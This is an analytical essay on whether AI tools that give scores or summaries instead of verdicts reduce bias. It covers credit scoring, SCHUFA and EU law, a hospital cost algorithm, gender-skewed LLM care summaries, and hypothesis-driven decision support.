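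The score changed how people made these decisions but did not settle them. McLaughlin and Spiess, and separately Albright, describe how a recommendation can expose a judge to blame or protect her from it, and a score without a recommendation may have some of the same effect. The result is limited evidence that people resist scores. Loan officers had already screened out most weak applicants, so committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided without a score and mostly chose how much to lend. By the third month, they decided as often without a score as with one, probably because they had learned to guess it.

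Branches in the trial had fewer defaults and more profitable loans than similar branches outside it. Paravisini and Schoar's main results cover output, default and profit, so they do not show whether the score made lending fairer.

### Officers who adjust the machine

Costello and colleagues tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a machine's advice. In November 2018 they added a slider to the Credit2B screen for about half of 428 suppliers. Users could raise or lower a customer's recommended credit line with the slider, and were instructed to do so if they had private information about the customer. The other suppliers saw the same screen without the slider.

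Suppliers had departed from the recommended credit lines even before the change. The average gap between the recommended line and the customer's actual debt was 62%, though about a quarter of loans matched the recommendation almost exactly. The gap grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider, who made many small cuts and a few large increases and moved some lending towards customers with lower scores.

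Customers of the suppliers with the slider later improved their payments and credit scores more than the control group's customers did. But the suppliers' discretion made a measurable difference only for private companies with no public accounts and no social media presence, about which the software had little information. Where several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk but also won more sales. They may have chosen this trade-off, since they cared about selling goods as well as about the payment the model was predicting. The trial lasted only three months after the slider appeared, and one of the researchers, Costello, sits on the platform's advisory board.

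Results from a Chinese lender are similar. People made its loan decisions until 2020, AI alone made them until mid-2023, and officers who see the AI's recommendation have made them since, according to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides on the research. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that officers added more profit to the AI's recommendations when a loan depended on information that is hard to put into numbers, and less when officers' interests conflicted with the company's. The study was observational, so other differences between loans could explain part of the pattern.

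In a more recent field experiment by Tian Lu, loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question AI recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The officers still saw the recommendations, so the experiment does not show how they would have decided with a prediction alone.

People do worse when they replace the software altogether. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car loans, found that automated underwriting (judging an application and setting the loan's terms) earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriting, with 6.8% lower default rates. People matched the machine on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on riskier and more complicated ones. This casts doubt on the idea that people should handle the difficult cases, unless the cases are difficult because data is missing, as with Costello's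 private companies.

### Changing the inputs

Loan officers who can't change a cut-off can sometimes change an applicant's score by altering the data. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl (2013) for the point that loan officers have an incentive to manipulate information to get applications approved. The 2013 study looked at a bank that based its loans on recorded data alone and paid officers according to how much they lent. When an applicant missed the cut-off, officers often re-entered the data with different values until the applicant passed. Loans with more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were not just correcting typing errors.

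The bank had taken away the officers' discretion over the decision, but they regained some of it through the data. If they use it more readily for applicants they like, the estimate will reflect their favouritism, and a colleague who sees only the final number will take it for a neutral prediction.

BancaMia's score was easier for officers to influence, because it included their own ratings of how well the applicant knew the business, how organised the business seemed and how good the information was. An officer who tends to think women less organised would raise female applicants' estimated risk without misreporting a fact. The model also used the applicant's gender and age directly. Officers advised riskier applicants to ask for smaller loans. This is probably good advice and improves their chances of approval, but it means part of the decision happens before there is an application to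 score.

### Disparities under people and software

If loan officers' discretion were the main source of racial gaps in American lending, automated underwriting should shrink those gaps substantially. The evidence is mixed and differs between loan pricing and approval.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues estimated in a 2019 version of *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more interest on home-purchase mortgages than comparable borrowers, or about $240 a year on a $300,000 loan. For refinancing, the gap was 0.036 points. The disparity was about 40% smaller among online lenders that relied on algorithms. In the 2022 published version, however, these lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only for some government-insured loans. Lenders also use software to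 set prices, and it can charge more to people who are less likely to shop around.

In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) compared lenders' approval decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which do not take race into account. The systems themselves were less likely to approve minority applicants, who had lower credit scores on average and borrowed more relative to their means. Recorded risk factors explained all but one to two percentage points of the gap in refusals, and the researchers think that risk factors missing from their data explain at least some of the remainder. So prejudice in the final human decision could account for only a small part of the gap. The rest would remain if lenders hid the recommendation from officers but still showed them the credit score.

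Small-business lending gives a stronger case against human discretion. During the pandemic, the US Paycheck Protection Program guaranteed loans to small firms, so lenders bore no credit risk but still chose which firms to serve. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues found in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* that automated online lenders made about 17% of all the loans but more than half of those to Black-owned firms. When traditional banks automated their processing, they lent more to Black-owned firms. Much of the advantage came from automation making small loans worthwhile and reaching more places, as well as from removing prejudice. Because lenders had no credit risk to assess, they also had no score to misread.

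The third premise, that people's discretion is less biased than the verdict, therefore fails in the small-business programme and gets little support from the mortgage results. Those results also depend on treating the recorded risk factors as fair measures of risk, which they may not be.

### Thin files

Credit scores predict less well for some groups than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined the credit records of 50 million Americans with data on their mortgages, incomes and backgrounds. Nobody can see whether a refused applicant would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether the person repaid other debts, such as a car loan. A widely used credit score performed 7% to 9% worse for minority or low-income mortgage applicants on a measure of ranking accuracy also used for pretrial tools.

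A model might predict less accurately for a group because its designers fitted it badly or because the data on that group are less informative. To separate these causes, Blattner and Nelson trained a separate model for each group, gave minority groups more weight in training and tried advanced machine learning on hundreds of features. None of these changes narrowed the accuracy gap much. Differences in applicants' credit files explained about half of the gap. Minority and low-income applicants more often had thin files, with few loans or few years of history, and their files also differed in past defaults and in the variety of loans.

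A thin file can cost a reliable borrower a loan even if the model makes no systematic error. Suppose the true risks in a group of applicants average 14%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Each person's file gives a reading of their risk that is right on average but contains some random error. The best estimate starts at the average and moves towards the reading by a fraction

w = spread² / (spread² + error²)

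Suppose an applicant's file gives a reading of 6%, 8 points below average. If her file is long and its error has a standard deviation of 2 points, w is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8, and her estimate is 14 − 0.8 × 8, or 7.6%. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the error in credit scores is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If her error were that much larger, at 4.4 points, w would fall to about 0.45 and her estimate would rise to 10.4%. A bank with a cut-off of 10% would lend to her in the first case and refuse in the second.

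The bank would lend to about 13% of the group if everyone had long files and about 7% if everyone had thin ones, though their true risks are the same. If the group's average risk were below the cut-off, the effect would reverse and noise would help weak applicants get loans.

Unlike the model that adds three points to everyone in group B, this one is right on average. About 10.4% of the applicants with an estimate of 10.4% will default, so the model passes a calibration test and the bank has no fixed error to subtract. If the word "refuse" is removed, the officer still sees the same 10.4%, and she can't tell from it whether the applicant is a mediocre borrower with a long history or a good one with a short history.

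A loan officer could help by finding out more about an applicant with a thin file, for instance by asking for bank statements or proof of rent. Costello's suppliers and Chen's loan officers added most in such cases, so this is probably where discretion has the best chance of helping. But the officer needs the time and a reason to look. An officer who only applies her own cut-off to the estimate will reproduce the problem.

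Blattner and Nelson estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half. Among minority applicants, nearly half of the extra approvals would go to people whom it was already efficient to approve. Blattner and Nelson also explain that the problem sustains itself, because someone who can't get credit today will have less of a credit history tomorrow. More flexible models may not help, and they cite work by Fuster and colleagues suggesting that such models can even lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups.

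### The SCHUFA judgment

European courts have had to decide whether a score like SCHUFA's is information or a decision under data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA refused to tell the woman who had lost her loan how it weighted her data, saying this was a trade secret. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score already counted as an automated decision.

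In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability. It was also concerned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, would owe the applicant no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't give one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score.

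The ruling depends on how banks use credit scores. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's account, in which banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. A bank that often lends to people with poor scores would be using the same number as information. A credit score, like a ranked list of job applicants, can therefore be a decision at one institution and evidence at another, and it makes no legal difference that the score doesn't explicitly recommend refusal.

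Automated decisions covered by Article 22 are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the applicant must have safeguards, which include the right to have a person intervene if the decision rests on a contract or consent. The article gives a bank a reason to have an employee review the score before it refuses an applicant. But she may not exercise any judgement, and if she sees only the noisy estimate, her intervention may change little.

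Applicants can't see how a bank reaches its decision, so it is hard for them to prove that a score decided it. In January 2026 a Bavarian appeal court, the OLG Bamberg, read Article 22 narrowly in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026). It held that creating a score or passing it on was not enough to trigger the article, and that the automated decision had to take legal effect without a third party stepping in and taking responsibility for it.

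On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for consumers to prove that a credit score led to a refusal. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that if SCHUFA sends a bank a score and the bank refuses the applicant soon afterwards, courts will now presume that the score was the cause. Rijo reports that the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the types against each other, and it can't refuse with a general appeal to business secrecy.

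SCHUFA still won all four appeals, which went back to a court in Dresden to be heard again. Hubrig objects that people can demand this fuller explanation only after they have suffered a disadvantage, such as a refused loan. Someone therefore can't use it to check her score for errors before she applies for a mortgage.

A new section of Germany's data protection act, in force since 20 November 2026, allows some scoring that Article 22 would otherwise forbid. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), the country's data protection authorities say that scores outside Article 22 still need a legal basis, like any other use of personal data. They want agencies and lenders that use legitimate interests as that basis to consider the reasons for the new section's restrictions, whether or not the score feeds an automated decision. The same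 expectation would therefore apply to information-only scores.

### What an explanation must contain

A second CJEU case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. The company had relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which didn't tell the customer how it had reached the result.

According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could make sense of it. It may be better to explain how different data would have changed the result, for instance that the customer would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show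 the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

An explanation of this kind could reveal a wrong entry in a file, or a definition of default that counts a late payment as a failure to pay. It would be less useful to someone with little credit history. She might be told, accurately, that five more years of history would have changed the decision, but she would have no error to correct.

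### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act lists software that assesses people's creditworthiness or sets their credit scores as high-risk, except for software that detects fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias and design the systems so that people can oversee them. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that these duties were postponed and will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, is urging banks to test their models for bias now, because retraining a model takes months.

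Article 6 of the Act exempts a listed system that doesn't materially influence the decision, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. A company that sells scores without recommendations might hope to qualify by arguing that the lender decides. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their economic situation or reliability. Nobody in the SCHUFA case disputed that the scoring was profiling. The CJEU also refused to treat the score as a mere preparatory act under the GDPR, so the company can't rely on that argument under either law.

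Article 14, on human oversight, covers systems that provide information as well as those that make recommendations. It requires that the people in charge can understand a system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. But an officer can stay alert and still not know which estimates are wrong, and her employer's rules may leave her no choice. If a bank forbids its staff to lend when the estimate is above 10%, they can't disregard the number, however well they understand it. Some suppliers in Costello's study similarly required their staff to follow the recommended credit line.

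## Bias in the choice and wording of evidence

A bank's rules can turn a credit score into a refusal, but many people who use AI information are free to decide for themselves. The fourth premise of the argument for withholding verdicts also requires that the information not steer them. A system that recommends no action can still bias a decision by predicting the wrong thing, omitting relevant facts, or describing accurate facts in words that make a case look more or less serious than it is.

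### A score for cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, with records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients. The software scored each patient's risk from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. The score came with no recommended action for the much larger group of other patients above the 55th percentile. The hospital referred them to their own doctors, who got background information and considered whether each patient would benefit.

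The software did not use race, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The reason was label bias. The software used the next year's medical costs as a stand-in for need, but the American health care system spends about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because poverty makes it harder to get to appointments, many Black patients trust doctors less, and some doctors treat them differently.

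The score predicted cost accurately. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Noise in the credit scores of people with little credit history is also hard to see, but more data would reduce it, whereas more cost data would only make this software better at predicting cost, which is the wrong target.

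The researchers then trained three models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model rated highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
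| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Choosing a different target for the model to predict nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected, but made it somewhat worse at identifying expensive patients. Optum, the company behind the software, repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the model predicted a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Changing the format of the output could not have achieved this, because the bias was in the scores.

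### The vendor's defence

Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusions misleading. Healthcare Finance News quotes the company describing the cost model as "just one of many data elements" for selecting patients. A fuller quotation in the AI Incident Database shows that Optum considered the doctor's expertise the most important of the other elements. This resembles the general argument for information-only design, which relies on people to weigh an estimate well.

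Obermeyer and colleagues could test the defence because they knew whom the hospital had enrolled. Black patients made up 19.2% of that group. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic illness at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected little of the bias, though they had information from the patients' records.

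The test is a little unfair to the doctors, because enrolment also depended on factors the simulation left out, such as which practice a patient attended, and because the 26.9% comes from an illness-prediction model that the doctors did not have. Still, Optum's defence depends on doctors noticing when a Black patient is sicker than her score implies, and the enrolment figures provide little evidence that they did.

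The weight a score gets may also depend on how extreme it is. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones. So a score may be one piece of evidence among many for most families but the main one for a few.

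Two field experiments in child protection suggest the opposite. In a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026) reports more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no evidence that the score widened racial gaps. In *Better Together?* (2025), access to an algorithm cut child injuries by 29% and reduced the surveillance of Black children. Workers looked more carefully at other information that the algorithm emphasised, and they investigated children at greater risk regardless of the score.

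In both experiments, the information influenced people's decisions, apparently for the better. The fourth premise still fails, because a score that can improve decisions without naming an action can also make them worse. But the results do count against treating all influence as a fault. Whether the influence helps depends on what the score predicts, and Optum's software predicted cost.

### Care records with the gender swapped

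Much of the evidence people use is text, and hospitals and councils have begun to use language models to condense it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether a summary changes with the patient's gender. He took social workers' 200- to 500-word descriptions of the needs of 617 older people in one London borough and used a language model to make a copy of each with only the gender swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He left out records that would not make sense after a swap, such as those about mastectomies or domestic violence.

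Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024, and BART and T5 were from 2019. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women, BART's and T5's showed some but in no consistent direction, and Gemma's showed the most. The table counts words in Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
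|---|---|---|
| Terms about physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms about mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |

Some of the gap came from which details Gemma included. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the matching woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Rickman checked whether the models had invented illnesses for men or left them out for women. He found 18 invented medical terms in about 1.6 million checks across all four models, so the models had left illnesses out for women.

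The rest of the bias came from wording. Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes described a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A care manager who read only these sentences would probably see the man first.

Most pairs of summaries differed less than the quoted ones, which Rickman chose to illustrate the pattern. Men's summaries contained about 5% more terms for physical health. The models were small, and newer ones may do better or worse. He repeated the analysis on about 400 invented case notes and got similar results for both Gemma and Llama 3. The main limitation is that he measured differences in text and not in decisions. He expects in-person assessments to reduce the effect of a slanted summary but thinks it optimistic to rely on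 them to remove it.

### One file, two summaries

*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) notes that there are several valid ways to summarise the same text. Suppose Mrs Hall's file contains the following facts. She is 84 and lives alone. She has fallen twice in three months and spent four days in hospital after the second fall. She skips lunch on most days. She washes and dresses herself, which takes an hour. Her daughter visits every Sunday, and she turned down a carer in the spring. Here are two summaries:

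- "Mrs Hall, 84, lives alone. She has fallen twice in three months and spent four days in hospital. She skips lunch most days and takes an hour to wash and dress."
- "Mrs Hall, 84, lives independently and sees her daughter every week. She washes and dresses herself and has declined a carer. She has had some recent falls."

Every sentence in both versions is true. The care manager can make ten visits this week, and everyone else waits a month. She visits anyone she thinks has more than a 20% chance of going back into hospital during that month. With the same cut-off and the same good judgement, she might put Mrs Hall's chance at 30% and visit her after reading the version with the hospital stay, or put it at 10% and leave her to wait after reading the one with the daughter.

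Adding the hospital stay and the missed lunches to the milder summary would correct the omissions, but the wording would still matter. "Washes and dresses herself" and "takes an hour to wash and dress" describe the same morning. Vicente and Matute cite a long line of research in which people judge the same facts, including facts about medical treatments, differently depending on whether they are described positively or negatively.

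Suppose a council's software writes the more worrying version for 60 of every 100 men with files like Mrs Hall's and for 50 of every 100 women. For every 100 men and 100 women, ten more men than women get an early visit, even though no summary contains a mistake.

The position of information in a file can affect a summary, as gender can. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues had language models summarise product reviews and news interviews, and about 6% of the summaries leaned markedly towards the start of the text. If a care file runs in date order, a summary like that could leave out the person's most recent fall.

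### From the summary to the decision

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) reports a simulation of hiring in which one language model summarised résumés and another chose whom to interview. The gap in interview rates between the most and least favoured groups was 5.2 percentage points when both models saw the applicants' names and 2 points when only the deciding model did. More than half of the gap therefore seems to have come through the summaries.

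Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested whether an applicant's name changes how a model summarizes their résumé. They created about a thousand artificial résumés, gave each one eight different names that suggested a race and a gender, and collected nearly a million summaries from four models. Each summary had three factual sentences and one on how well the applicant suited the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the evaluative sentence sometimes did, mostly in the open-source models. For one applicant to a chief executive job, the summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under one name and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under another.

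Two models then scored the applicants out of ten. The table shows how often changing an applicant's name moved their score across a pass mark of 6 when Gemma had written the summaries.

| What the judging model read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The evaluative sentence, which comes closest to a recommendation, made decisions least stable. A summary that combined it with the facts did about as well as the résumé. This gives some support for summaries that keep to facts, though Rickman's care summaries show that the choice of facts can be slanted too. No group consistently gained or lost from the evaluative sentence, so the harm was closer to random error than to discrimination. But the judges were models, and Nghiem and colleagues say that future work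 should compare them with human recruiters.

In a shopping experiment, seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a language model's summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) describes the summary readers as 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms.

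That is a very large effect for a change of tone, and it overstates what an ordinary summary does, because the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had changed the tone drastically, for instance from negative to positive. In their wider tests, only 26.5% of summaries changed the tone at all. The participants also risked nothing by saying they would buy a radio. A care manager has more reason to be careful, though she may have less time for each file than a shopper has for a review.

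A trial that Banal-Estañol and colleagues registered in January 2026, *Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?*, bears more directly on information-only design. Assessors score a proposal's social impact, read an AI-generated text about it and can then revise their score. Some texts give only evidence and others argue a case, and there is also a control group. If the evidence-only texts move scores as much as the arguments do, leaving out the argument would do little to limit the AI's influence.

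### Checking the summary against the record

One could reply that a careful reader can check a summary against the original record, unlike a bare "refuse".

Some systems make summaries easy to check by linking them to the patient's record. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested such a tool. All the physicians said they would probably use it, but it did not save them significant time, and some ignored the summaries entirely after noticing small inaccuracies. Links also help doctors catch invented details more than omitted ones. A doctor can click on "some recent falls" to find the dates, but a summary that leaves out a hospital stay has no link to it.

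AI summaries seem to leave information out more often than they invent it. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians used an AI summary tool in real patient records and gave 147 sets of comments, most of them positive. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than inventions. In one case the tool changed a "moderate" heart valve problem to "severe". The physicians caught these errors while researchers were asking them for feedback, and they may catch fewer in ordinary work. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* cites earlier studies in which physicians did not reliably find or correct mistakes in transcribed notes.

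Time is the main obstacle to checking summaries against the full files. Suppose Mrs Hall's care manager gets 30 files a week, and each takes 20 minutes to read in full and one minute in summary. Reading all the files takes ten hours, and reading the summaries takes half an hour. If she checks every summary against its file, she saves no time. If she checks one in ten, she spends an hour on three files. She will most likely choose summaries that look odd, and the mild version of Mrs Hall's looks normal.

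Sometimes there is no independent record to check. Social workers in Britain increasingly use AI tools that transcribe and write up their conversations with clients. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?* describes research on these tools in 17 local authorities. If nobody keeps the recording, the AI's note is the record, and any slant in it passes to everyone who reads the file later.

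The fair comparison, however, is with what people would otherwise read, and human authors also select what to include. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summaries better than their colleagues' at avoiding important omissions, but much worse at leaving out unnecessary detail. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* reports that the model's one-line summaries received higher ratings than the physicians' in a blinded comparison. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found omissions and invented details in a sample of 100 visits, but individual errors had little potential for harm on average. A manager who has no summary may not read the file, and Rickman cites cases in which people suffered avoidable harm because workers did not know what was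 in their records.

None of these ratings can rule out bias between groups. The clinicians who compared AI summaries with their colleagues' summaries saw little bias in either, but this kind of bias can be detected only by comparing the text that the same file produces for a man and for a woman, and a reader normally sees one version.

### Why a tilt is hard to count

Verdicts are much easier to audit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested language models on pairs of job applications that were identical except for the name, asking for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether to advance the candidate. Bias could then be measured as the difference between the two groups' "yes" rates. Every tested model released since 2024 showed either no significant gap or one of up to three percentage points in favour of Black-sounding names. This method measures unequal verdicts, but wrong verdicts are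 harder to count, in hiring as in lending.

An audit that checks only an AI system's verdicts can miss bias in the accompanying text. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems suggested jobs for Italian graduates whose profiles varied by gender. The suggested jobs and industries did not differ detectably between men and women (p = 0.27 and 0.38), but the adjectives describing the graduates did (p = 0.002).

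Auditing wording requires deciding what counts as a difference, and the available tools are poor. Rickman tried three programs that rate the tone of a text. He discarded one because it gave different ratings to identical notes about men and women. The other two barely agreed (a correlation of 0.09) and found gender gaps in opposite directions for BART's summaries. Counting words was more informative, but with thousands of words to test, a strict significance threshold misses real differences and a loose one finds false ones. BART called women's decisions "unwise" 12 times and men's 5 times, which is not a statistically significant difference, though one such sentence could change how a social worker treats a client.

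Group averages can also hide the problem completely. Nghiem and colleagues' evaluative sentences would have passed a standard audit because no group did worse overall, although a change of name could still keep an individual from getting an interview. In 72% to 88% of the cases where a change of name altered the wording sharply, running the model again with the same name also altered it sharply. An employer could therefore run each résumé twice and have a person review those whose wording changes sharply. This would not catch a consistent bias, such as a model that plays down women's illnesses every time.

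A council can test summarising software for gender bias before buying it by running a thousand old files through it with the genders swapped, whereas nobody can ask a social worker to write up the same visit again as if the client were a man. Rickman has published his code and wants regulators to require such tests for long-term care. Testing was harder in Obermeyer's case because the researchers needed patients' diagnoses and laboratory results to find the bias behind an accurate cost forecast, and outsiders seldom get that kind of access.

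If women in a borough wait longer for a visit than men with similar files, records of decisions alone will not show whether the bias is in the summaries or in the managers' judgment. When software recommends an action, an auditor can compare the advice with what the person did, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail judges. A summary contains no advice, so the auditor would have to give managers both versions of the same file and see whom they visit first.

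## Designs between information and verdict

People can easily ignore a tool that only informs them, while a verdict can lead them to abandon correct judgements. Designers have tried several ways to keep a verdict's accuracy while reducing its influence. The software can respond to an option the person proposes, withhold its advice until they have made a first judgement, list several possible answers, or handle only some of the cases.

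### Evidence for and against a proposal

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against that option and any others you raise. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. Miller thinks most decision software works like Bluster and proposes hypothesis-driven support, which works like Prudence.

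Suppose the loan officer's screen shows "refuse" with the reason "two missed payments". She wanted to know whether the applicant would repay, but now she has to work out whether the software is right. The reason supports only the refusal. A longer explanation of the refusal would list the weaknesses of lending and none of its strengths, so an officer inclined to lend would get no help testing her own view. Miller argues that people in this position tend either to fixate on the recommendation or to dismiss it, and that they lose control over which options they examine.

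Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, instead of a single best one. If the doctor opens basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour of it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. She can then open melanoma and compare the evidence for it.

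*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind for skin-cancer images. The tool uses weight of evidence, which in its standard form depends on how much more common a feature is when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. In lending, for example, if 30% of borrowers who default have a missed payment on file and 10% of those who repay do, a missed payment triples the odds of default. The weights come from past records and carry any bias in them. If lenders had recorded late payments more strictly for group B, a missed payment would be weaker evidence of default for a group B applicant, but a lending tool would still triple the odds.

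Experiments testing how well the design works have had mixed results. In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people with hypothesis-driven support made better decisions than people with recommendations, relied less on wrong advice and took about as long. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and its participants made little use of the evidence. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the design barely changed people's standard of evidence, but decisions took much longer than with a recommendation.

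The extra time matters in many allocation decisions. Miller recommends the design for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore, and accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale. These conditions exclude a Kentucky bail judge with a few minutes for each case and a recruiter with 2,404 applications. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues interviewed seven intensive-care doctors and nurses and concluded that such demanding work needs tools that are quick and simple to use. The clinicians also said they rely on what they see from the end of the bed, such as a patient's behaviour. This is a good reason to leave the judgement with them, but a list of evidence from the monitors would omit those observations.

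Confirmation bias is a more serious objection, because a person who chooses which option to examine may examine only the one she already favours. Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Hypothesis-driven software makes that search easier because it shows the evidence against every option a person opens.

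A tool that shows the evidence for each option separately, without recommending one, can leave room for bias. Suppose a loan officer distrusts group B, and two applicants, one from group A and one from group B, have identical files with steady deposits and two missed payments. She opens "lend" for the group A applicant, sees the deposits and stops reading. For the group B applicant she opens "refuse", sees the missed payments and stops. She now has a respectable reason for each decision, and the bank has no recommendation on file to compare them with. The experiments measured accuracy, time and reliance, which would not reveal this double standard. A tool that always showed both options side by side would make it harder to sustain.

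### Advice after a first judgement

A smaller change is to keep the recommendation but delay it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals. They were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and swap it for one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested swaps and explained them, but it missed the main source of carbohydrate on a quarter of the questions.

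Some participants saw the advice at once. Others got one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered alone and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table pools them and therefore does not isolate the effect of a first judgement.

| Share of answers | No AI | Advice at once | Advice delayed or on request |
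|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
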